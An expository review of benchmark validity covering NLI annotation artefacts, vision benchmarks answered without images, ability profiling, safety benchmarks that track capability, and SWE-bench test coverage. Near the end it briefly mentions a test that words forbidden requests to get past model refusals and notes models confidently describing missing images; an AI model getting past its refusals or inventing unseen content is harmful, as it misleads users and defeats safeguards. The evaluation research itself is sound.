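In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a stronger neural model on ten datasets, giving it only the hypotheses. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them and only equalled that baseline on the other four. It succeeded for different reasons in different datasets. In SNLI, all 52 uses of "Nobody" they counted were in contradictions. In FN+, a program had made many of the hypotheses by swapping single words, and the swaps that changed the meaning often broke the grammar, as in "That is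 the way the system creations". Of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labelled as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of those it correctly labelled as entailed.

On a third dataset, SPR, the hypothesis-only model got 86.6% right, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that saw both sentences. This result is harder to judge because the hypotheses are statements such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", and a reader also knows, without the other sentence, that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this regularity from broken grammar because it holds in the world and not just in the dataset.

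Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which their classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three systems that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such systems rely heavily on the cues and that researchers had overestimated progress. The hard part probably exaggerates the problem, since the wording of its hypotheses misled one classifier and may mislead other systems in the same way. The later experiments with edited premises showed that a system that sees both sentences can use the premise even where it doesn't need to.

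Deleting the easy examples does not repair the dataset. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in the other two classes, so it becomes a clue to them. Replacing the crowdworkers with language models does not help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on sentences written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on another's than on SNLI, which suggests that language models share writing habits of their own.

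### Swapping the evidence

Some benchmarks get their labels from rules of thumb, for example rules about the type of question, instead of from annotators. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, argues that such benchmarks need two separate checks. One measures how well metadata, such as the question type, predicts the labels, and the other measures whether the answers depend on the evidence:

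metadata ratio = accuracy from metadata alone / accuracy of the full system

evidence effect = accuracy with the right evidence − accuracy with swapped evidence

In the second check, Shao pairs each question and its label with evidence from another item. The table shows the evidence effect in percentage points. FEVER is a dataset of claims to verify against evidence. Shao made the labels for the HotpotQA version by rule.

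| Dataset | Simple word-frequency model | Transformer language models |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1 | 26 to 37 |
| FEVER | 13 | 63 to 68 |
| HotpotQA with rule-made labels | about 0 | 0.2 or less |

The result for SNLI depends on the model. The premise appears to make no difference with the word-frequency model, but it does with all four stronger models. Shao therefore recommends repeating the test with stronger models whenever the effect is near zero. The effect stayed near zero on HotpotQA, but 578 of the 600 test items have the same label, and a model that saw only the question got 97.5% right. The HotpotQA result reflects the rule-made labels more than the benchmark as researchers normally use it.

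Shao's main argument for using both checks rests on an artificial version of HotpotQA, where metadata alone reaches only 64% of the full system's accuracy, yet swapping the evidence changes nothing. This shows that a metadata check can miss the problem, but not that it does so in practice, because Shao constructed the case and found no existing benchmark like it.

A large evidence effect also shows less than it seems to. With swapped evidence, one model gave no verdict on at least 1,980 of 2,000 FEVER claims. That is the sensible response to irrelevant evidence, but it counts as an error because the label stays the same. As with the mismatched premises of Elazar and colleagues, a model could do well only by detecting that the two texts are unrelated. Shao acknowledges that the test does not measure the quality of reasoning.

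### Image and video questions without the images

Current language models encode far more knowledge than BERT did, which gives them more ways to answer a question about a picture they have not been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six image and video benchmarks, leaving out the pictures but keeping the prompts unchanged. In a separate test without pictures, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time, which the researchers call a mirage.

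The table gives accuracy without and then with images for three benchmarks, with the first figure calculated from the published counts. The chance level assumes five options per question on the first two benchmarks and four on the third.

| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |
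| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

Asadi and colleagues report that, averaged over the six benchmarks, models keep 70 to 80% of their scores without images. Those scores include correct guesses, so the percentage overstates how much of their performance above chance they keep. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 keeps 63% of its score but only 45% of its margin over chance. Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, where adding images raised its accuracy by 36.7 and 39.9 points, more than it scored without them.

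They trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 public training questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, without including the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading image models and scored more than 10% above the average radiologist. Because it was trained on the benchmark's own style of question, its score isn't evidence that it knows more radiology, but it does show that a model can score highly on ReXVQA without seeing an X-ray. To find out whether the very best score requires the images, someone would have to train an equivalent model on the same questions with the images and compare the two.

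Other benchmarks vary widely. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on three benchmarks. *VMMU* (2025) introduces a Vietnamese benchmark and reports a test of commercial models.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.6% | 62.1% | 25% |
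| RealWorldQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.5% | 70.2% | not given |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.3% | 84.5% | not given |
| VMMU | Average of commercial models | 51.5% | 72.7% | 25.9% |

MMStar's first figure is so close to chance because the benchmark excludes questions that language models could answer without the image. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored only 1 to 9% without the image. *MM-CoT* (2025), a visual reasoning benchmark, reports drops of 30 to 70% when models lose the video and 30 to 60% when they lose the image. By the working definition, these benchmarks and those in both tables require their images, because models score far higher with the images than without, but many individual questions in the tables can be answered without them.

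How much of a benchmark a model can answer without the images depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried than when they removed the image without telling it. Benchmark makers often use such prompts to find questions that don't need the image, so they may miss some. An image model can also be worse at text than the language model it is built on. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), LLaVA did worse on text-only exam questions than Vicuna, its underlying language model. Testing an image model without images can therefore understate how many questions can be answered from the text alone.

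### Luck, memory, knowledge and patterns

Lucky guesses can make a benchmark seem less dependent on its images than it is. Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 74 to 77% of the questions in each of the three benchmarks in their table. But three models guessing independently at random would remove about 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option questions.

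Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, checked the rule with five models on 4,751 questions from ten datasets. It caught 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, while independent guessing would catch 69.9%. The text may still help, because two factors lower the observed figure. GPT-5.5 left 79% of its answers blank without an image, and models that share the same knowledge tend to get the same questions right. But the comparison shows that the rule cannot separate a solvable question from a lucky guess.

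Deleting the questions also distorts the set that remains. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 got only 15.4% right with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Deleting questions whose plausible answer is correct leaves a higher share whose plausible answer is wrong, much as in the hard part of SNLI.

Repeated answers are a better safeguard against lucky guesses. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) asked five models each of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks eight times, without images. It classed a question as not needing its image if more than 50% of the forty answers were correct, or more than 80% for yes-or-no questions. Few questions would pass that threshold by guessing alone, but 40.7% did. Average accuracy without images was 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU, the source of MMMU-Pro.

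Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, try to separate what a model already knows from patterns it could learn from the benchmark. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four and score it on the fifth, and repeat this until they have scored every part. They then compare the result with the same model's score before this training. The score should rise if the benchmark contains patterns the model did not already know.

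| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | Qwen2-7B after training | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not tested |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The Qwen2-7B columns mostly show the average probability that the model gave to the correct option, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's accuracy, but MMMU and VSI-Bench still clearly differ. GPT-4o answers half of MMMU correctly without images, but training on other MMMU questions adds little, so its success probably comes from what it learned before. VSI-Bench contains many patterns that an ordinary test without images doesn't reveal. For example, more than half of its counting questions have the answer 2. When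 Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 similar questions, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them, so most of the apparent progress in spatial understanding didn't require video.

The test does not separate general knowledge from memory of the questions, since a model could have acquired either before training on the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues found that, without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better when the prompt named the benchmark. The model may have seen the questions, or the name may only have made typical answers more likely. Memory of the questions is a less likely explanation for their X-ray result, because the text-only model they started from came out about nine months before ReXVQA. For reading tests, the fictional passages that Sugawara and colleagues suggest would rule out both general knowledge and memory of the questions.

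A question may be fair even if a strong model can answer it from prior knowledge. A patient's history makes some diagnoses more likely before anyone looks at the scan, and a doctor should use that history. Poliak and colleagues cite an older definition of inference, under which a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more probable. "Paris is the capital of France" is true whatever the premise, so it doesn't test the relation between two sentences. By the same reasoning, a medical question that a model can answer from the history alone can belong in a test of medical skill, but a correct answer is no evidence that the model can read scans.

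Researchers can test whether a model uses the picture by replacing it instead of removing it. Ahmed and colleagues show each question with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another patient's X-ray) and a wrong image from another field. A model that relies on knowledge will give the same answer each time, while one that relies on the picture should object to the replacements or describe what they show. Before special training, the models they tested answered 45 to 88% of the questions with black or wrong images as if they had the right image. Training on such examples cut this to 3 to 18%. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images from the same field, so these are a stricter control than black images.

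None of this changes the ranking of models much. Yuan and colleagues also removed questions that nearly all models solved and questions with faulty answers, which left 7,262 of the original 23,250. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but their order stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Asadi and colleagues report that rankings changed on two of their three benchmarks. In both cases, two models swapped places and finished about one or two points apart on roughly 500 questions, a difference that could easily be chance. A stable ranking does not prove that the original benchmarks measured vision, because the retained questions count towards both scores, and models that are good with images also tend to be good with text.

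## Do language-model benchmarks measure the abilities in their labels?

Researchers often name language-model benchmarks after an ability. They use GSM8K to test mathematical reasoning and LogiQA, a set of four-option questions about short passages, to test logical reasoning. The removal tests described so far are hard to apply here because researchers can't delete logic from a question as they can a date or a picture. Instead, they have damaged the parts of a model that seem to carry an ability, rated how much of each ability a question requires, and compared the scores of many models.

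### Damaging a model one ability at a time

*Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) starts from ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of facts. For each ability, a language model wrote 2,000 four-option questions meant to depend mainly on it. Ten volunteers then each read 50 questions and chose the ability each one tested. They chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time overall, but only 74% of the time for the ability they found hardest to identify.

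The next step is to find the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model, that matter most for each set of questions:

importance of a weight = | slope of the loss with respect to the weight × value of the weight |

The product of a weight and its slope estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 has an importance of 0.1. For each ability, Kim and colleagues make a damaged model by setting the most important 1.024% of the weights in the feed-forward (MLP) layers to zero. They leave the attention layers, which combine information from different words, unchanged. When they removed weights there too, the model's text became incoherent and its accuracy on GSM8K fell to about 9%.

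Each damaged model then takes the benchmarks, and the loss becomes an Ability Impact Score:

score = (original accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

If a model falls from 85% to 70% on a four-option test, the score is 15/60, or 0.25. A negative score means the damage improved the result. The table gives some scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Ability whose weights were removed | GSM8K | LogiQA |
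|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 0.091 | −0.010 |
| Relations between people or things | 0.087 | −0.007 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 |
| Common sense and causes | 0.058 | 0.033 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.033 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that GSM8K depends most on factual recall and relations and only moderately on quantitative reasoning, and that LogiQA depends more on time and common sense than on deduction. But the LogiQA scores are all tiny, and the gap between 0.033 and 0.019 is at most about one percentage point of accuracy. Kim and colleagues describe the negative scores as gains of one to two points, but by their formula, a score of −0.010 on a four-option test is a gain of at most 0.75 points.

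The GSM8K result is surprising because every question requires the solver to calculate a number. Removing the "quantitative reasoning" weights lowered accuracy only from 0.773 to 0.742. The formula gives a score of 0.04 for that drop, but the paper's table lists 0.060. Either GSM8K needs little arithmetic or the model could still do arithmetic without those weights.

The evidence favours the second explanation. The same damage lowered accuracy on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, from 0.179 to 0.136, which is a score of 0.24. The paper's table gives 0.070 instead, but in both sets of figures the "quantitative" weights matter more for factual questions than for word problems. In one printed example, a woman works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes in every hour, and the model has to say how long she walks in five days. The correct answer is 200 minutes. A model with damaged feed-forward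 layers answered 12,000 because it counted five minutes of walking for every minute of work, though it multiplied correctly. Kim and colleagues do not say which ability they had targeted in this example.

Kim and colleagues do not report two checks that would help separate the loss of one ability from general damage. Each damaged model could take all ten sets of diagnostic questions, to see whether it fails mainly on the set for the missing ability. Another model could lose the same number of randomly chosen weights, to see how much harm random damage does. Without these checks, the ten fairly similar GSM8K scores, from 0.044 to 0.091, could largely reflect general damage. All ten diagnostic sets also use four-option questions, so some of the selected weights may help the model pick an option rather than exercise the ability.

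Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and compared the profiles with a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.64, and they took values above 0.5 as a sign that the models agree. But the chance level is higher than 0.5, because the measure reaches 0 only if two profiles have no ability in common, and profiles spread over ten abilities nearly always overlap. On the published formula, two unrelated profiles made of ten numbers drawn evenly at random and rescaled in the same way would score roughly 0.75 to 0.8. So an average of 0.64 is no evidence that the profiles describe the benchmarks and not just the individual models.

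### Rating what each question demands

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) wrote 18 rubrics for rating benchmark questions rather than models. Each rubric rates a question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how long it takes to work through. Length matters because ten easy sums marked as a single item are harder to get right than one sum, even though they require no better arithmetic. A nineteenth measure is how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

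The ratings make it possible to check a benchmark against its makers' description. Zhou and colleagues use two criteria:

- Sensitivity: on each ability that the benchmark is meant to measure, the demand levels have a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1.
- Specificity: on every other scale, the mean is below 2.

None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. Only five were sensitive to any ability their makers set out to measure, and six were sensitive to nothing at all. The table gives some examples.

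| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Intended demands that vary enough | Other demands that vary enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | None | Applied and social sciences |
| LSAT (law school admission) | Analytical and logical reasoning, reading | None | Everyday knowledge, social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | None | Attention and scanning |
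| TempReason | Reasoning about time | None | Everyday knowledge |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | Applied sciences | None |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning, abstraction | Attention, finding relevant information |

A benchmark can fail the sensitivity criterion and still require the ability. If every LSAT question demanded logic at level 4, the standard deviation of the demand levels would be 0 and the test would fail the criterion, though nobody could pass the test without logic. Such a test would be bad at showing *how much* logical ability a system has, which is a different fault from a coverage gap. Benchmarks with low demands throughout, such as TimeDial and Date Arithmetic, come closer to having a coverage gap. GPT-4o gets almost 99% on both.

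Zhou and colleagues also have to translate the benchmark makers' terms into the 18 scales. No scale covers reasoning about time, so they count it as quantitative and logical reasoning. A different translation could change the verdict on TempReason. The specificity criterion is also strict, because a realistic medical calculation requires finding the numbers in a patient's notes, and few doctors would call that skill irrelevant.

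Demand profiles can explain why one system gets very different scores on benchmarks with the same label. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier part of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the harder part of OlymMATH. Researchers describe all four as reasoning tests. The harder OlymMATH questions demand more reasoning than the easier ones. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH questions but much more knowledge of natural science.

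Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it solves half the questions, counting only questions with no higher demand on any other scale. They put the DeepSeek model at 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, whereas a typical GSM8K question demands only 2. On their account, lowering the model's ability to 3 would hardly affect its GSM8K score, but lowering it to 1 would reduce the score greatly. Similarly, Kim and colleagues may have found only a small loss because their damage weakened the skill without bringing it below the level the questions require.

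The ratings also predict success on questions a system hasn't attempted. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to predict from the 19 ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They measured the forests' performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.84 on new questions from tasks used in training, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones, and its score fell further than the forests' did on new benchmarks.

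This is good evidence that the ratings capture what makes questions hard, but weaker evidence that they separate 18 abilities. In the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), six of the dimensions were enough for comparable predictions. Questions that are hard in one respect also tend to be hard in others, and the ratings for abstraction correlate above 0.8 with those for critical thinking and for logical reasoning.

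### A language model as the annotator

Having people rate every question on 18 scales would be very expensive, whereas a language model can do it quickly and apply the same instructions each time. To check GPT-4o's ratings, Zhou and colleagues asked five people to rate a sample and then agree on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good, and the five people's agreement with one another before their discussion was 0.83. The index compares the spread of the ratings with the spread of random ones, so it tends to be high on a scale where most questions clearly belong at 0. Mind modelling is probably such a scale, since most of the benchmarks don't require it.

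GPT-4o also rated many questions that it could not answer. It solved 34.4% of OmniMath and 27.2% of ChemLLMBench, a chemistry benchmark. A rater may recognise that a problem needs advanced mathematics without being able to solve it, but it is harder to tell level 4 from level 5 without knowing how to reach the solution. The battery has very few good questions at the top level, which limits its use for testing the much stronger models of late 2026.

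The main limitation is that the ratings describe how a question *ought* to be solved, and a better annotator would not change that. A rater who sees one question at a time will miss a pattern like the one in the giraffe questions, and the guessability measure accounts only for obvious cues. High demand for logic on a benchmark therefore shows that its questions ought to be solved with logic, but a removal test is still needed to find out whether systems can answer them without it.

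### Inferring abilities from patterns of scores

Psychologists usually approach this problem by giving many people many tests and checking whether tests of the same ability agree more closely than tests of different ones. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes the standard mathematical version, the latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

For one language model, x is the list of its benchmark scores and f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, called factors. The table L shows how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor, and e contains effects specific to a single benchmark, such as confusing instructions. If mathematics benchmarks all depended on one factor and history benchmarks did not depend on it, the label "mathematical ability" would have some support.

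*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. The choice of models can produce this result even if the benchmarks measure different things. If pupils aged 6 to 18 all take the same spelling and arithmetic tests, the older ones will do better on both, so the scores will correlate strongly even though spelling and arithmetic are different skills. A collection of language models is similarly mixed, because large recent models do better than small old ones on almost everything.

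Kearns tried to account for this by including each model's size. The analysis used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic puzzles. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64 but fell to 0.48 after controlling for size. Kearns also replaced the usual straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, which levels off near the guessing rate and near 100%.

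| Assumptions | Share of common variation, largest factor | Second-largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, size left out | 72% | 16% |
| S-shaped curve, size left out | 41% | 37% |
| S-shaped curve, size included | 41% | 36% |

The dominant factor disappears in the last row. Kearns credits this largely to separating size from ability, but the middle row shows almost the same split without any information about size, so the curve accounts for nearly all of the change. The new factors still correlate with size. When Kearns used the full model to predict scores on a task left out of the analysis, its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, and the difference was not statistically significant. The number of abilities these benchmarks seem to measure therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

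*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compares labels directly, using 53 models. Model rankings on knowledge benchmarks correlated with rankings on reasoning benchmarks about as strongly as rankings within either group correlated with each other. Summarisation was the only capability label that was distinct from the others. The same caution about mixed populations applies, since the analysis doesn't control for the models' general ability.

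For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, or free answers graded by a language model) predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When the comparison distinguished only between grading by a language model and all other formats, a shared concept no longer predicted similar rankings. General ability is unlikely to explain this, because it would raise correlations whatever the format. These scores therefore partly measure how well a model handles a particular way of asking questions and grading answers.

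### Safety labels and general capability

A wrong label has practical consequences when developers use a benchmark to show that a system is safe. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether supposed safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. Then they computed the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

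Two benchmarks of alignment, in the sense of giving people the answers they want, correlated strongly with capability among 26 chat models. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous answers. For comparison, the average correlation between ordinary capability benchmarks was 0.68. A company could therefore raise its alignment score by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

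A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. More capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes, in which case a sound measure of those mistakes would also track capability. Safety can also fall as capability rises. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-2 but can be judged less safe, because it could help with weapon designs that are beyond GPT-2. Ren and colleagues themselves warn that a low correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality.

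Later studies found less uniform results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. This may mean that some of the benchmarks are poor tests, or that "bias" covers several distinct behaviours that need not occur together.

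BBQ is a bias benchmark made up of questions about social stereotypes. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ agreed more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, with a difference of 0.15 in average correlation. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Companies often report accuracy on BBQ as the only bias result for new commercial models, so an improvement in reasoning could be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

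OR-Bench, a safety benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmless requests, does not have this problem. It fit its own label much better than it fit any of the capability labels.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a benchmark measures the ability in its label can depend on the scoring rule. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether each is unsafe. The main score is F1 for the "unsafe" label. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

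F1 scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly passed, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16. A researcher would conclude that R-Judge largely tracks capability if they used F1, but that it hardly does if they used the other measure.

Wang and colleagues also compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, but it correctly judged only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge safe, the lowest share of any model. The AgentHarm score does not separate refusal from failure, so a model that tries to do harm but lacks the skill also counts as safe, which may have helped Llama-3.1-8B.

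Scores on the two benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across the first seven models, which suggested a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so studies of a few models can easily find patterns that are not there.

AgentHarm scores did correlate with scores on a separate test, in which researchers word forbidden requests to get past a model's refusals. After adjustment for general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, with wide uncertainty (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests count compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports reading AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour, but not of other parts of agent safety, such as resisting instructions hidden in a web page.

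## Do coding benchmarks test software engineering or only passing the supplied tests?

In most coding benchmarks, the annotation is a set of tests that run a system's code and check whether it behaves as expected, so many different solutions can count as correct. But a programmer who fixes a fault usually has to satisfy requirements that the tests don't cover.

### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a test

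*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known benchmark of this kind, draws on 12 Python projects on GitHub, where programmers share code. Users report faults or request features in posts called issues. A programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after the rest of the change, and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 problems.

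A system gets the text of the issue and the project's pre-fix code, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to edit the code without seeing the tests. The scorer then runs the tests that the original fix turned from failing to passing, along with others (a median of 51) that check whether existing functions still work. The issue counts as resolved if every test passes.

Jimenez and colleagues define the task as producing a pull request that addresses the issue and passes the related tests. The scorer runs only the tests, so it counts any change that passes them as addressing the issue. In about 60% of the problems, only one test goes from failing to passing, so that test alone checks whether the new behaviour is right.

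The selection also excluded changes that came without new tests, such as documentation rewrites. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the benchmark's most widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects. OpenAI released that version in August 2024 because some of the original tests rejected correct fixes and some issues were too vague. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

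### What reviewers found in code that passed

In a 2025 trial, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, although models were doing well on coding benchmarks. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined whether the scoring could explain this discrepancy. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, 18 issues from two large projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The model passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR reviewed 15 of the model's solutions by hand and judged that none could be merged without further work.

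| Problem found by reviewers | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 2 of 4 |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four passing solutions fit to merge, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole task. METR's own staff made these judgements from only four solutions, and both projects have stricter standards than much commercial software.

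METR (2026) then ran a larger comparison with actual maintainers. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change, and METR told them to overlook missing tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the rate at which the models passed the tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing. The published figures imply that,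 before the adjustment, maintainers accepted a little under 40% of these changes.

The maintainers rejected changes mainly because they did not fix the fault, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes from it that passed the tests but did not work properly. With Claude 4 Opus, many of the failures shifted from failed tests to poor quality alone.

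Only some of these reasons show a gap in SWE-bench's coverage of its task as Jimenez and colleagues defined it, which is to resolve the issue. Tests that pass a change that leaves the fault in place or breaks something else miss part of that task. Clumsy code that fixes the fault completes the task and falls short only of the broader one of writing code that a project would accept. The rejection rate therefore overstates the gap for the stated task, but it is the right figure for anyone who reads the score as a measure of software engineering.

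Minor complaints do not seem to explain the result. METR also scored the changes by a looser standard, counting a change as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being fit to merge. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, and the models' scores were again roughly half their test scores.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments from the maintainers and revises the change. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the acceptance rates may not hold for models from late 2026.

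### Tests that miss faults and tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict and fail a correct solution for a reason outside the task, such as the name of a function. In Messick's terms, this is construct-irrelevant variance, while a weak test that passes a solution missing part of the task shows construct underrepresentation.

The two errors can cancel out in the total score. Suppose a system correctly resolves 60 of 100 issues. If strict tests reject 10 of those solutions and weak tests pass 10 of the 40 incorrect ones, the system still scores 60, although a fifth of the verdicts are wrong.

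OpenAI's 2026 audit dealt mostly with strict tests. It examined the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One issue asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned. A working solution that used another name would fail.
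- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue did not describe. One original fix had dealt with three separate faults in a mathematical function. The benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

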